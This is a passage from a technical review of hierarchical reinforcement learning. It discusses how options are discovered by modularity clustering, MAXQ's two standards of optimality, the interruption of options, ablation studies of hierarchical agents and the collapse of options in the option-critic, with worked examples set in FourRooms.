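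They add that the problem is milder in small networks with a few clusters that aren't nested, which describes FourRooms fairly well. But even in the simplified four-room network, cutting one room into strips of 10 and 15 cells lowers Q by only about 0.001. An option that leads from one strip to the other would end at a line that matches no feature of the environment. Two algorithms, or two runs of one algorithm, could easily disagree about whether to include that option.

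### Rooms that merge in pairs

Fortunato and Barthélemy found that the highest score can also belong to the wrong division. Their example, put in terms of a task, is a ring of 30 small rooms with five states each. From any state the agent can move directly to any other in the same room, which gives ten links per room. One link leads from each room to the next. The network has 30 × 10 + 30 = 330 links, and the link counts within a room sum to 22. With each room as its own cluster,

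$$Q_{\text{single}}=30\left[\frac{10}{330}-\left(\frac{22}{660}\right)^2\right]=0.876$$

If neighbouring rooms form pairs, each cluster has 21 links inside, including the one between the two rooms:

$$Q_{\text{pairs}}=15\left[\frac{21}{330}-\left(\frac{44}{660}\right)^2\right]=0.888$$

An algorithm that found the true maximum would return 15 pairs of rooms, even though each room is fully connected internally. Pairing each room with its neighbour on the other side would give exactly the same score. An agent with options only for moving between pairs would have no option for moving between the two rooms in a pair.

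The chance term causes this. As the ring grows, the number of links expected by chance between two particular rooms falls, until even a single link exceeds it and merging the rooms raises the score. This happens once the ring has more than 22 of these rooms, or more than 82 rooms of five by five cells. FourRooms is far too small to show the fault, but a large office building is big enough. The fault is common in real networks. Fortunato and Barthélemy divided a yeast gene network into nine clusters by maximising Q, then searched inside each cluster and found 57 smaller ones that also met the definition. They advise anyone who uses the method to do this second search.

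### Levels, resolution and null models

Keeping several levels of clusters is a good way to handle this problem, because a lower level may still separate rooms that the top level merges. *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity* (2014) tested repeated splitting of clusters on a ring of 24 such rooms. In all three runs, the first split left several rooms together and the second separated every room correctly. The Louvain algorithm instead only merges clusters from one level to the next, so an early cluster that straddles a doorway will straddle it on every higher level.

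Adjusting the resolution parameter, ρ, helps less. For the ring of five-by-five rooms, merging two neighbours raises the score once the ring has more than 82ρ rooms. Evans and Şimşek use ρ = 0.05, which lowers the limit from 82 rooms (at ρ = 1) to four. Good and colleagues note that values below 1 also produce more near-ties. In the simplified four-room network with ρ = 0.05, the four single rooms score 0.9631 and two pairs score 0.9628. The low value does correctly give the open 10 by 10 grid its highest score as a single cluster, but this again depends on size, since an open 22 by 22 grid scores higher when cut in half.

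No single value of the resolution parameter works for a building with both very large and very small rooms. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011) show in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* that low values merge small clusters and high values split large ones. When cluster sizes varied widely, no value avoided both errors, even in networks where other methods found the clusters easily. The review *Community detection in networks* (2016) describes a more promising approach, which is to cluster again inside each cluster with a separate resolution parameter for each.

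Evans and Şimşek kept several levels and varied the parameter ρ. In Rooms and Towers of Hanoi, they tried values from 0.001 to 100. Lower values consistently gave faster learning, and values of 10 or more were hardly better than single moves. They argue that there may be no bad choice of ρ, since lowering it adds levels and generally leaves the existing ones intact. This is some evidence that the clusters are stable, but the test mainly measured learning speed, which doesn't show whether another division would have done equally well. They report no comparison with a random graph or an open grid, and no measure of how far the clusters agree between runs of the Louvain algorithm.

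### Reclustering after resampling

Another check is to cluster slightly altered copies of the data. *Mapping change in large networks* (2008) replaces each link's weight with a random draw centred on the observed value, clusters the new network, and repeats this about 1,000 times. Groups of nodes that stay together in nearly every copy are unlikely to be accidents of the sample. *Non-parametric resampling of random walks for spectral network clustering* (2013) does something similar with the transition probabilities of a random walk, which would suit reinforcement learning well.

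An agent's transitions are not independent, however, because each one starts where the last one ended. *Resampling effects on significance analysis of network clustering and ranking* (Mirshahvalad, 2012) compared two ways of resampling a network of scientific citations. Drawing citations one by one understated how much the link weights vary, compared with drawing whole articles with all their citations. By analogy, an experimenter should resample whole episodes, because resampling single transitions would probably make the clusters look more certain than they are.

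An incomplete state graph can also have a falsely high modularity score. In *Modularity and edge sampling*, McDiarmid and Skerman (2021) consider a network observed by checking a random selection of its possible links. They prove that if the full network has a high score, the observed one probably will too, as long as the expected number of observed links is large. Ruling out a falsely high score requires the expected number of observed links per node to be large. An exploring agent doesn't sample links at random, because it sees only those along its own path. In a gridworld it can't meet the stronger condition either, because no cell has more than four neighbours.

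The test in which Evans and Şimşek's agents built the graph during exploration comes closest to such a check. One agent clustered from scratch after each of five updates, while the other kept its old clusters and only assigned new states to them. The first agent eventually performed better. Evans and Şimşek explain that the second kept mistakes it had made when it had seen little of the grid. The early clusters were therefore partly a result of incomplete data, though the experiment did not measure how many were affected. *Identifying Multi-Level Behaviour Hierarchies Using Modularity Maximisation* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Bath, also explores building such hierarchies incrementally.

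### Reward and large tasks

The state graph contains no information about reward, so moving the goal from a doorway to the middle of a room doesn't change the clusters or the options. Evans and Şimşek expect this to make the options useful for many tasks in the same environment, but they did not test transfer. The drawback, as with the doorway options, is that a goal in the middle of a room gets no option of its own.

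The graph also cannot have one node per state when the state is a camera image or a set of continuous measurements. Someone must then decide which states count as neighbours, and the clusters depend on that decision. For Pinball, a task in which the agent steers a ball around obstacles, Evans and Şimşek sampled 4,000 positions and linked each to the ten nearest by straight-line distance. The clusters followed the gaps between obstacles reasonably well, but two points on opposite sides of a thin wall could count as neighbours. Evans and Şimşek report no learning results for this task.

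Recent work on large tasks mostly estimates the Laplacian's eigenvectors with a neural network, which avoids building the graph. *Inter-Agent Relative Representations for Multi-Agent Option Discovery* traces this approach through several methods since 2018, including ALLO, a 2024 method that is less sensitive to its settings. Wayfarer, the agent in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, uses such a representation to find options in video games from a single stream of experience. Applying the method to video games is an advance in scale, but it makes the first test harder to apply because there is no known layout to compare the learned representation with, as there is in a gridworld.

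## Can a subtask be solved without knowing what it is for?

A cluster boundary marks a place where an option could end. The option passes the second of the five tests only if the agent can learn it without knowing what it will do afterwards. Many subtasks that look self-contained fail this test, and the consequences can be serious.

Suppose an agent is in a room with two doors. Door A is 3 steps away, and the goal is 10 steps beyond it. Door B is 5 steps away, and the goal is 2 steps beyond it. Every step earns a reward of −1. The agent has two subtasks, "leave the room" and "go to the goal", and learns the best policy for each separately. The best policy for leaving the room doesn't take the goal's location into account, so it uses the nearest door, A. The agent therefore walks 3 + 10 = 13 steps to the goal, although the route through door B takes 5 + 2 = 7.

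### Two standards of optimality

The agent has solved both subtasks perfectly but the whole task badly. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000), Dietterich named the two standards involved. In his method, MAXQ, a programmer supplies the hierarchy of subtasks and the agent learns a policy for each one.

- A policy is hierarchically optimal if it earns the highest total reward of all policies that the hierarchy allows.
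- A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best one for that subtask's own reward, given the policies of the subtasks it calls.

The 13-step route is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal, because the same two subtasks also allow a policy that always leaves through door B.

Dietterich chose the weaker standard, recursive optimality, on purpose. It lets the agent solve each subtask without reference to its context, which makes the subtask easier to share and reuse. MAXQ keeps the two apart by splitting the value of calling subtask *j* from a parent task *i* into two terms:

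$$Q(i,s,j)=V(j,s)+C(i,s,j)$$

V is the expected reward while the agent carries out *j*, and C is the expected reward from then until the parent task is complete.

The main example used to explain MAXQ is a taxi that fetches a passenger and delivers them. In one state, the taxi needs one move to reach the passenger, one action to pick them up, seven moves to reach the destination and one action to put them down. Delivering the passenger earns 20 and each of the ten actions subtracts 1, so the state is worth 10. MAXQ stores this as −2 for fetching the passenger and 12 for everything after that. If the passenger wants to go somewhere else, the 12 changes and the −2 stays the same. The driving subtask can also ignore whether there is a passenger in the taxi, so the agent can use it for both fetching and delivering.

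### Repairing the two-door task

One fix is to give the subtask some information about what follows. MAXQ lets the programmer add a pseudo-reward, an extra reward that the agent receives only during learning and only for the state in which a subtask ends. With a pseudo-reward of −10 at door A and −2 at door B, leaving by A is worth −13 and leaving by B is worth −7, so the agent now learns to use door B. Dietterich points out that the recursively optimal policy is also hierarchically optimal if the programmer guesses the right values for the end states and the subtask has access to all the single-step actions.

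But the subtask then depends on its context. Suppose the goal moves to 2 steps beyond door A and 10 beyond door B. With the old pseudo-rewards, the agent still leaves by door B and takes 15 steps, when it could have taken 5. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that finds the pseudo-rewards automatically, starting with guesses and revising them after each solution. It converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but the agent has to solve the whole hierarchical problem repeatedly, which is not always faster than solving the original problem with a flat agent.

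A better fix is to replace "leave the room" with two options, "reach door A" and "reach door B". The high-level policy compares 3 + 10 with 5 + 2 and picks door B. If the goal moves, only that choice changes. Wen and colleagues proved that one option per exit is sufficient when exits are deterministic.

Having a separate option for each door gives the agent more choices. In a building with ten such rooms in a row, there is one sequence of "leave the room" options, but there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences of door options. An agent that learns values doesn't need to try every sequence, but it has to learn two values at each decision instead of one. With many exits, as on the open floor described earlier, the extra choices can add as much planning as the options save.

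The two-door problem doesn't arise when a subtask can end in only one state. According to Dietterich, this is why earlier researchers had not noticed it. With discounting, though, the best way to reach a single end state can still depend on the value of what comes after it. Suppose a room has one door, 4 steps away. An 8-step route to the same door lets the agent pick up a coin worth 1 on the fifth move. If *V* is the value of standing at the door and γ = 0.9, the direct route is worth 0.656*V* and the detour is worth 0.656 + 0.430*V*. The detour is better only if *V* is below about 2.9, because the extra delay loses more value when *V* is larger. This doesn't happen in FourRooms, where the only reward is at the goal.

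Subtasks that each look sensible can also fail in combination. In another of Dietterich's examples, a robot has to go from a left-hand room to a goal in the right-hand room. The subtask for the left room ends when the robot leaves it. The subtask for the right room might naturally end when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves. But from most cells in the right room, a door is nearer than the goal, so the robot returns to the left room, whose subtask sends it back, and it loops forever. Counting only the goal as success fixes this. A programmer can spot this mistake in a two-room task, but an agent that discovers its own subtasks has no programmer to do so. Dietterich warns that such errors are hard to avoid in more complex tasks.

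### Chaining options in a plan

Planning with options adds a requirement about the past. George Konidaris, a co-author of the overview by Klissarov and colleagues, has worked with several colleagues on how a robot can plan with skills it has learned. The condition they use for chaining options is that the distribution of an option's end states must not depend on where the option started:

$$P(s' \mid s,o)=P(s' \mid o)\quad\text{for every } s \text{ in the start set of } o$$

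The condition makes plans easy to check. Suppose option 1 ends inside the start set of option 2 with probability 0.95, and option 2 ends inside the start set of option 3 with probability 0.9. The agent can then start all three in turn with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. This calculation is exact because it doesn't matter where in its start set option 2 begins, so a planner needs only one probability for each pair of options.

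The option "leave by the nearest door" breaks the condition. It may end at door A from half the cells in a room and at door B from the other half. If the next option can start only at door A, the average chance of continuing is 0.5, but the chance from any particular cell is either 0 or 1. The planner therefore has to keep track of the exact starting cell, so the option no longer simplifies the plan.

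An option can meet either Konidaris's condition or context-independence without meeting the other. An agent can learn "leave by the nearest door" without knowing what comes next, but where it ends depends on where it started. In the room with the coin, the option always ends at the same door, but the best route there depends on what comes next. A fully self-contained option must meet both conditions. "Reach the east doorway" meets both in FourRooms when moves are reliable. In the original version, moves are unreliable and the agent sometimes slips through the wrong door. The risk of this depends on where it started, so Konidaris's condition holds only approximately.

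When the state has many variables, few options meet the condition exactly. A robot that carries a key to a door ends in a different state from one that arrives without it. Konidaris and his colleagues therefore also consider options that set some variables, such as the robot's position, and leave the others unchanged. A planner can still chain such options if it keeps track of the unchanged variables.

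*Autonomous Option Invention for Continual Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Nayyar and Srivastava, 2024) makes a similar requirement part of option discovery. The agent should be able to learn and run each option independently, and options should have few side effects and well-defined end points. The agent learns which set of variables matters most to its value estimates in each part of the task, and it ends an option where that set changes. In large versions of the taxi task, it invents four main options: driving to the passenger, picking them up, driving to the destination, and putting them down. These resemble the subtasks Dietterich designed by hand, except that he used one driving subtask for both journeys. The agent's options were useful, but the two driving options seem to contain much the same skill.

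### How much value a set of options can lose

An option that is not perfectly self-contained may still be good enough. *Value Preserving State-Action Abstractions* (Abel, Umbanhowar and colleagues, 2020) studies how much value an agent can lose by relying on such options in a finite MDP. The analysis uses a state abstraction, which is a grouping of states. Each option belongs to one group, can start anywhere in it, and ends when the agent leaves it. The doorway options in FourRooms have almost exactly this form.

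The value loss of a set of options is the gap, in the worst state, between the best achievable value V\* and the value of the best policy that the agent can build from those options. A simple bound on this loss follows from adding up errors. Suppose that wherever the agent has to choose, it has at least one option with the following property: if the agent runs the option to its end and then behaves perfectly, it gets at most ε less than V\*. An agent that always picks such an option loses at most ε at its first choice, at most γε at its second, and so on:

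$$V^*(s)-V_{\text{options}}(s)\;\le\;\varepsilon+\gamma\varepsilon+\gamma^2\varepsilon+\dots=\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

If every option lasts at least *k* steps, the agent makes fewer choices and the bound falls to ε/(1 − γᵏ). With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the loss is at most 0.5 for options of any length and at most 0.12 for options that last five steps or more. But a longer option usually has a larger ε, so it is not necessarily safer. In the two-door room, where there is no discounting, "leave by the nearest door" loses 6 steps, and it could lose 60 over ten such rooms in a row.

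Abel and colleagues also show that, under suitable assumptions, the loss can stay small when options are built on top of other options. This matters for methods that produce several levels, such as the clustering in the previous section, because small losses could otherwise add up across levels.

*Learning Abstract World Models for Value-preserving Planning with Options* (2024) starts with a given set of options. The agent learns a simplified description of the state that loses little value when the agent plans with those options. The description is continuous because some options need more precise information than a list of symbols such as "in the left room" can provide.

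Guarantees of this kind apply to the policies that an agent could build from its options, but the agent may still fail to find a good policy during learning. A small value loss also doesn't show that an option is valid, because the set of all single-step actions has a value loss of zero but contains no subtasks.

### Dropping an option before it ends

The agent doesn't have to run every option to its end, as it has so far. While an option *o* is running, the agent can compare Q(*s*, *o*), the value of continuing with it, with V(*s*), the value of letting the high-level policy choose again. Sutton and colleagues proved that if the agent drops an option whenever Q(*s*, *o*) < V(*s*), its new behaviour is at least as good as the old in every state, and strictly better in any state from which there is some chance of an interruption. For example, an agent that navigates from landmark to landmark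 can turn towards the next landmark as soon as it is within range, cutting the corner.

The improvement leaves the option policies unchanged, but it requires accurate values for states reached partway through an option. Dietterich explains that the high-level policy normally has to learn values only in states where an option may start or end. To choose again at any moment, the agent needs values in every state and at every level, which takes more exploration, computation and memory. He still found many problems where the improvement justified these extra demands.

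Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, show that interruption removes only part of the loss. They divide the loss into execution loss, which comes from running options to their end when the agent is in use, and policy loss, which comes from training the high-level policy on the assumption that options will run to their end. Interruption leaves the policy loss because a policy trained on that assumption may choose differently from one that expects to choose again at every step.

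They illustrate the split with a small grid in which two corridors lead around a block of obstacles to the goal. The left route takes 12 steps and the right takes 14. Each step earns a reward of −1, with no discounting. A subtask is to reach one of the cells exactly five steps away. When the agent enters the corner cell at the foot of either corridor, it has a 50 per cent chance of jumping along that corridor, by two cells on the left and by all eight on the right.

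| What the high-level policy was trained for | Runs each option to its end | Chooses again at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Running each option to its end | −12 | −11 |
| Choosing again at every step | −14 | −8 |

The four returns come about as follows.

- −12: The agent takes the left corridor. If it jumps, it lands one cell past its current target and walks back to finish the subtask, so the jump saves nothing.
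- −11: The same agent may now choose again after a jump. It continues upwards and arrives in 10 steps instead of 12, which makes 11 on average.
- −8: The agent takes the right corridor, where a successful jump puts it five steps from the goal. If the jump fails, it takes one step up and one step back to try again. These retries cost 2 steps on average, so the total is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8.
- −14: The agent has the policy that earned −8 but runs each option to its end. If it jumps to the top of the right corridor, it walks four cells back to its target halfway up.

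The ordinary agent's return is −12, which is 4 below the best return of −8. The execution loss accounts for 1 of these 4 points and the policy loss for 3, so an agent that can interrupt its options but keeps its old high-level policy recovers only a quarter of the loss.

However, the agent that earns −8 hardly uses its subtasks as units. While it waits for a successful jump, it picks a new subtask at every step and finishes none of them, so the subtasks are little more than labels for "up" and "down". Liu and Jing note that the agent's behaviour is also the best possible for a flat agent.

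### When choosing again is guaranteed to help

In general, Liu and Jing prove that the −8 agent's combination of training and execution is at least as good as the −11 agent's, and the −12 agent's is at least as good as the −14 agent's. Both results follow from training each policy for the way the agent then uses it. Comparing the −11 and −12 agents requires an extra assumption, which they call task-subtree compatibility. It holds if the hierarchy has only two levels or if every subtask that a lower-level task can call is also available to the top-level task.

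The assumption is necessary because a task in the middle of the hierarchy may have its own reward. When the agent returns control to the top, the decision may pass back down through that middle task, which chooses again based on its own reward. The new choice can be worse for the overall task than the subtask the agent just dropped. If the top task can call every lower-level subtask directly, it can always keep the better one. An agent with one set of options and a high-level policy meets this condition automatically. The taxi hierarchy doesn't meet it, because its top task can call "fetch the passenger" but not the driving subtask inside it. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply there, though choosing again may still help.

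The guarantee also assumes that the high-level policy is already optimal for the way it was trained. A partly trained agent has inaccurate value estimates and could interrupt a good option by mistake, so whether choosing again helps in practice has to be tested experimentally.

### Experiments with interruption

Liu and Jing tested the option-critic in FourRooms with two kinds of random event. In the slip version, a move sometimes takes the agent to a random neighbouring cell, and in the teleport version, to a random cell anywhere in the grid. They tested three event probabilities with either four or eight options, for 12 settings in total. The table gives the average number of steps to the goal when the probability was 1/3. In the last column, the agent ran each option to its end while collecting data but learned high-level values as if it chose an option at every step.

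| Random event | Options | Ordinary training, options run to their end | Ordinary training, chooses again | Trained for choosing again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | 4 | 48.8 | 41.8 | 16.5 |
| Slip | 8 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| Teleport | 4 | 138.4 | 110.2 | 72.7 |
| Teleport | 8 | 131.3 | 104.8 | 69.1 |

Choosing again reduced the average number of steps in all 12 settings, by between 6 and 28 per cent. The new training method reduced it further in all 12, and in ten of them this further reduction was larger than the first. The results are consistent with the theory, but they don't measure its two losses exactly, because the theory assumes that only the high-level policy changes. The new training method also changed the options, since the reward for ending an option depended on the new high-level values. Some averages are also uncertain. For example, the average of 41.8 has a standard deviation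 of 35.1 across ten policies, so a few very poor policies may account for much of the apparent 60 per cent improvement in that row.

They also tested an agent that sets target positions for simulated robots. On a task in which a four-legged robot has to reach a location, choosing again instead of running each option to its end raised the success rate from 91.7 to 94.0 per cent. With random events added, it raised the rate from 49.1 to 72.1 per cent, so it helped much more when the robot's movements didn't go as expected. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, training with a new choice at every step improved results by 0.5 per cent with two options and 7 per cent with eight, but both gains were small compared with the variation between runs.

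### Is the cost of commitment a test of validity?

The execution loss, which Liu and Jing treat as a fault to remove, might also serve as a test of the options. This is an inference, since they didn't design their experiments for that purpose. If an option matches a real part of the task, the reason for choosing it should rarely disappear before it ends, so the loss from finishing it should be small. An option may well end in the wrong place if the agent often does better by dropping it halfway. In the corridor grid, for example, the agent walks back to cells that matter only because they were five steps away when it chose them.

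However, a small loss alone is weak evidence. Options that have collapsed to single steps have no execution loss because they cannot be interrupted. The two-door agent whose only option is "leave the room" also has no execution loss while it is in the room, because it has no other option to switch to. It still takes 6 steps too many. The test can detect an option that ends in the wrong place only if the agent has a better alternative.

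A large loss can also be misleading. In the robot experiment, adding random events to the same task increased the gain from choosing again from 2.3 to 23 percentage points, so the amount of randomness in the environment has to stay the same in any comparison. The loss also depends on which alternatives the agent has. A doorway option may have a small loss when the only alternatives are other doorway options, but a large one when the agent can also make single moves and the goal is in the middle of the room.

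A fairer test would compare the learned options with control options that last equally long on average but end at arbitrary places. Both agents would need the same environment, the same alternatives and equally thorough training of their high-level policies. If having to finish the learned options reduced performance much less than having to finish the controls, that would be reasonable evidence that the learned options end in the right places. It would be evidence only about their end points, because an option can end in a good place and still contribute nothing to the agent's success.

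Commitment can also help during learning, even if it hurts performance afterwards. Klissarov and colleagues list it among the main ways options help exploration. On an open grid, an agent that picks a random direction at every move is typically about 10 cells from its starting point after 100 moves. If it keeps each direction for five moves, the typical distance is about 22 cells. An option that looks wasteful in a trained agent may therefore be the reason the agent found the goal.

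In the two FourRooms experiments that Liu and Jing discuss in most detail, agents that chose an option again at every step from the start of training did worse than agents that ran each option to its end while collecting data. They point to lost exploration and to a problem with the data. An agent that keeps dropping an option rarely reaches the point where the option would earn its final reward, and the actions that follow belong to other options, so the option's policy has little relevant experience to learn from.

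Their solution is to separate how the agent collects data from what it learns. The ordinary option-critic estimates the value of option *o* on the assumption that it will continue until its termination rule β ends it:

$$Q(s,o)\leftarrow r+\gamma\Big[(1-\beta_o(s'))\,Q(s',o)+\beta_o(s')\max_{o'}Q(s',o')\Big]$$

The new method still runs options to their end during training but learns high-level values for an agent that chooses again at every step:

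$$Q(s,o)\leftarrow r+\gamma\max_{o'}Q(s',o')$$

The second formula omits the termination rule. The rule still affects the data the agent collects and the reward each option's policy learns from, but the high-level policy no longer accounts for it when planning. An agent trained this way may perform very well while ignoring where its options end, so its success is not evidence that they end in the right places.

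## Do hierarchical agents succeed because of their hierarchy?

An agent with options usually differs from a flat agent in other ways too. It may reuse old data, explore differently or have more policies to train, and any of these could explain why it learns faster. These causes can be separated with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves the rest unchanged. In the best-known ablations of hierarchical agents, much of the advantage came from something other than the subtasks.

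### Replay and exploration in FourRooms

Jong, Hester and Stone (2008), in *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, suspected that experience replay explained many earlier successes. An agent with experience replay saves its transitions and reuses them to update its values, so it learns more from each move. Most discovery methods of the time used replay to train each new option's policy, but researchers then compared the resulting agent with a flat agent that had no replay.

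Jong and colleagues repeated this comparison in a version of FourRooms where the agent starts in the upper left room and the goal is near the lower right corner. Three agents learned with single moves for 20 episodes. The first then received options for reaching the four doorways, with policies learned by replay. The second replayed its saved data to improve its ordinary values, with the same number of updates but no options. The third carried on as before. Over 50 runs, the two agents with replay improved by the same amount, and both did much better than the third. The experimenters supplied the correct doorways, so poor subgoals can't explain why the two agents tied.

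An agent given the best possible doorway options from the start learned more slowly than the flat agent. Until the agent with options first finds the goal, all its values are zero, so it chooses at random. It has four single moves and up to four options, so about half its choices send it to a doorway at least five steps from the goal. From a doorway, the chance of choosing five single moves in a row is about 1 in 28, and those moves must also go in the right direction. The options did help when the agent received them after 20 episodes, or when it could not start them in the goal's room.

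This benefit disappeared when the agents explored using optimistic initial values. Such an agent assumes that every untried choice is excellent and lowers its estimates as it learns, so it has to try each poor choice often enough to rule it out, whether or not it has options. Even an agent with an option that led straight to the goal from anywhere learned no faster than the flat agent.

Options sped up learning a great deal when they replaced single moves. An agent that used only doorway options outside the goal's room, and only single moves inside it, had to learn about fewer than 30 states instead of 104. But the experimenters had told it which room contained the goal. Jong and colleagues point out that an agent that must explore three rooms to learn that it can skip them has already done the exploration that skipping them would save. It gains only if it can apply what it learned in those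 rooms to new ones.

### A flat agent with a hierarchical agent's data

A decade later, hierarchical agents could solve simulated robot tasks on which flat agents made almost no progress. Nachum, Tang and colleagues studied four such tasks for a four-legged robot in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* (2019). In AntMaze, the robot walks round a U-shaped corridor, and in AntPush it must first push a block out of its way. In AntBlock and AntBlockMaze, it pushes a small block to a target. The researchers trained each agent for ten million steps with five random seeds.

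In HIRO, their main hierarchical agent, a high-level policy sets a target position every ten steps, and a single lower-level policy earns reward for approaching it. HIRO therefore doesn't have options in the strict sense. They also tested an agent with separate option policies, but its options had a fixed duration too, so the results don't cover learned termination rules.

The ten-step interval affects both how the high-level policy learns and how the agent explores, so Nachum and colleagues varied the two separately. Intervals longer than one step all worked about equally well for learning. Longer intervals tended to help exploration in three tasks but made no difference in AntMaze. An agent that set a new target at every step still often made progress where a flat agent made almost none, so the length of the interval could not explain the whole gap between hierarchical and flat agents.

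They next trained a flat "shadow" agent alongside the hierarchical one. It took 30 per cent of its training data from the hierarchical agent and 70 per cent from its own attempts. It also learned from rewards added up over several steps, which spreads information about the goal faster. The shadow agent matched the hierarchical agent in every task except AntMaze, where it did slightly worse. A flat agent with multi-step rewards but no data from the hierarchical agent still failed, so the shadow agent's success depended on that data.

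The shadow agent shows that a flat policy can learn these tasks from good data. It doesn't show that a flat agent could have collected the data. For that, Nachum and colleagues built two agents with no high-level policy:

- Explore & Exploit has one policy that learns the task and another that learns to reach random positions. It switches between them at random.
- Switching Ensemble has five policies that all learn the task. It picks one at random and follows it for several steps.

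Explore & Exploit and Switching Ensemble each matched the hierarchical agent in three of the four tasks. Explore & Exploit fell behind in AntBlockMaze, and Switching Ensemble in AntPush. Both usually did better when they kept to one policy for several steps. Switching Ensemble is in effect a set of options with a high-level policy that chooses among them at random, so its success is evidence against the need to choose options well, but weaker evidence against the need for multi-step actions.

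In an experiment reported in an appendix, Nachum and colleagues merged each agent's separate neural networks into one network with several outputs. The agents then performed consistently worse, especially HIRO and Explore & Exploit. Separate networks therefore help these agents, but the designers imposed the separation, and it also helps Explore & Exploit, which has no hierarchy.

Five seeds per agent could easily be too few to detect a moderate difference. Nachum and colleagues limit their conclusions to the designs and tasks they tried and note that they didn't test transfer.

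### How the option-critic learns

Neither study examined an agent that learns where its options end. The option-critic does, and Bacon, Harb and Precup (2016), in *The Option-Critic Architecture*, designed it to need no subgoals or extra rewards. The experimenter chooses only the number of options, and every option can start anywhere. The agent then repeats these steps:

1. The high-level policy picks an option, usually the one with the highest estimated value and sometimes a random one.
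2. The option's policy picks a single move, and the agent observes the reward and the new state *s′*.
3. The agent corrects its estimate of that move's value, allowing for the chance that the option ends in *s′*.
4. The option's policy shifts probability towards moves with high values.
5. The agent adjusts the termination rule β according to the option's advantage, A(*s′*, *o*) = Q(*s′*, *o*) − V(*s′*). Here V is the value of letting the high-level policy choose again.
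6. The option ends with probability β. If it ends, the agent returns to step 1, and otherwise to step 2.

If ϑ stands for the adjustable parameters of the termination rule, step 5 is

$$\vartheta\leftarrow\vartheta-\alpha\,\frac{\partial\beta_o(s')}{\partial\vartheta}\,A(s',o)$$

*Temporally Extended Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) explains that an option becomes less likely to end if it is worth more than the expected value of switching, and more likely to end if it is worth less.

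Step 4 uses values for the whole task, so each option learns whatever raises the agent's total return. Bacon and colleagues present this as an improvement on subgoal methods, which don't account for how a change to one subtask affects the rest. But nothing in the training favours context-independent options.

The first results were encouraging. In FourRooms, the option-critic learned about as fast as flat agents. On average over 350 runs, it recovered faster when the goal moved after 1,000 episodes. Its options were more likely to end near doorways, although the goal was in a doorway for the first 1,000 episodes. According to Klissarov and colleagues, later researchers extended the method to deeper hierarchies and to learned start sets.

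### Why options collapse

Step 5 is the main source of option collapse. Suppose two options are worth 0.50 and 0.52 in some state, and V is the value of the better one. The weaker option has an advantage of −0.02, so it becomes more likely to terminate in that state. The better option has an advantage of 0, so its termination probability doesn't change. No option can have a positive advantage, so termination probabilities can rise but never fall.

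If V is instead the average value under a high-level policy that explores 10 per cent of the time, V is 0.519 and the advantages are −0.019 and 0.001. The better option then becomes slightly less likely to end, but this effect is 19 times weaker than the one making the other option more likely to end.

Value estimates also fluctuate during learning, so an option may end because another one looks better by chance. *The Termination Critic* (Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues, 2019) cites this noise as part of the cause. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) points to the more basic problem that an agent can earn the highest return without options.

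An option can also fail in the opposite way, by never ending. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Goal Spatial Navigation with Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Johnson and Weitzenfeld, 2025) describes both failures and notes that either one leaves the agent much like a flat agent.

### Longer options and more predictable ones

One remedy is to penalize the agent by η each time an option ends. Harb, Bacon and colleagues (2017), in *When Waiting is not an Option*, call this penalty a deliberation cost. They justify it with another of Herbert Simon's ideas, bounded rationality, which holds that a good decision-maker accounts for its limited time and computing power. The termination rule then uses A + η in place of A. With η = 0.03, the weaker option's value in the example rises from −0.02 to 0.01, so the option tends to continue. Longer options also incur the penalty less often. With γ =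 0.99, an option that continues with probability 0.9 at each step incurs a penalty of about 0.11η per step, compared with η for a single-step action. Harb and colleagues report better scores and more interpretable options in Atari games.

The fee makes options last longer, but longer options needn't suit the task better. Johnson and Weitzenfeld varied a similar penalty in a simulated robot version of FourRooms, with five runs for each value. These are some of their averages:

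| Termination penalty | Option length (steps) | Steps until learning converged | Shortest path found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 91,826 | 31.4 |
| 0.01 | 5.0 | 112,610 | 32.0 |
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 239,665 | 33.8 |
| 0.08 | 45.3 | about 500,000 (the limit) | 50.4 |

The agents whose options had collapsed to single steps learned fastest. In another of the paper's experiments, however, agents with learned termination converged in 118,490 steps, while agents whose options had to end at every step took 172,864. This difference was statistically significant but may not be reliable. The paper gives four separate averages for the ordinary option-critic in this maze, apparently with the same settings, and the average for forced termination falls within their range of 112,610 to 175,056.

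The same paper found that the option-critic converged in 175,056 steps in this maze, against 459,397 for PPO, a standard method for training flat agents. However, the option-critic had a replay buffer, which PPO normally lacks, so its advantage may not come from the hierarchy. Jong and colleagues identified this problem in 2008. Ending options where the environment divides also doesn't guarantee faster learning. When Johnson and Weitzenfeld fixed the end points by hand at the doorways and the goal, learning took about twice as long and the paths were longer. They suggest that fixed end points reduced exploration, which in the option-critic comes largely from trying different options.

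Harutyunyan and colleagues chose a more radical remedy, which removes reward from the termination rule altogether. Their agent instead makes each option's end state as predictable as possible, by minimising the entropy

$$H(X\mid o)=-\sum_x P(x\mid o)\log_2 P(x\mid o)$$

where P(*x* | *o*) is the probability that option *o* ends in state *x*, averaged over the states where it starts. An option that always ends in the same cell has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally likely to end in any of four cells has 2 bits. At zero entropy, an option also meets Konidaris's condition for chaining.

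Harutyunyan and colleagues tested the agent in FourRooms with a goal that moved among eight places. Its options ended in small regions, and it learned faster than an option-critic with a deliberation cost, whose termination probabilities tended to settle at 0 or 1 everywhere. But an option can reach zero entropy by always ending in the middle of a room. In planning, the learned options did about as well as the better sets of options aimed at randomly chosen cells. The method prevents collapse, but it doesn't show that the options match real parts of the task.

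### Does duration explain the benefit of more options?

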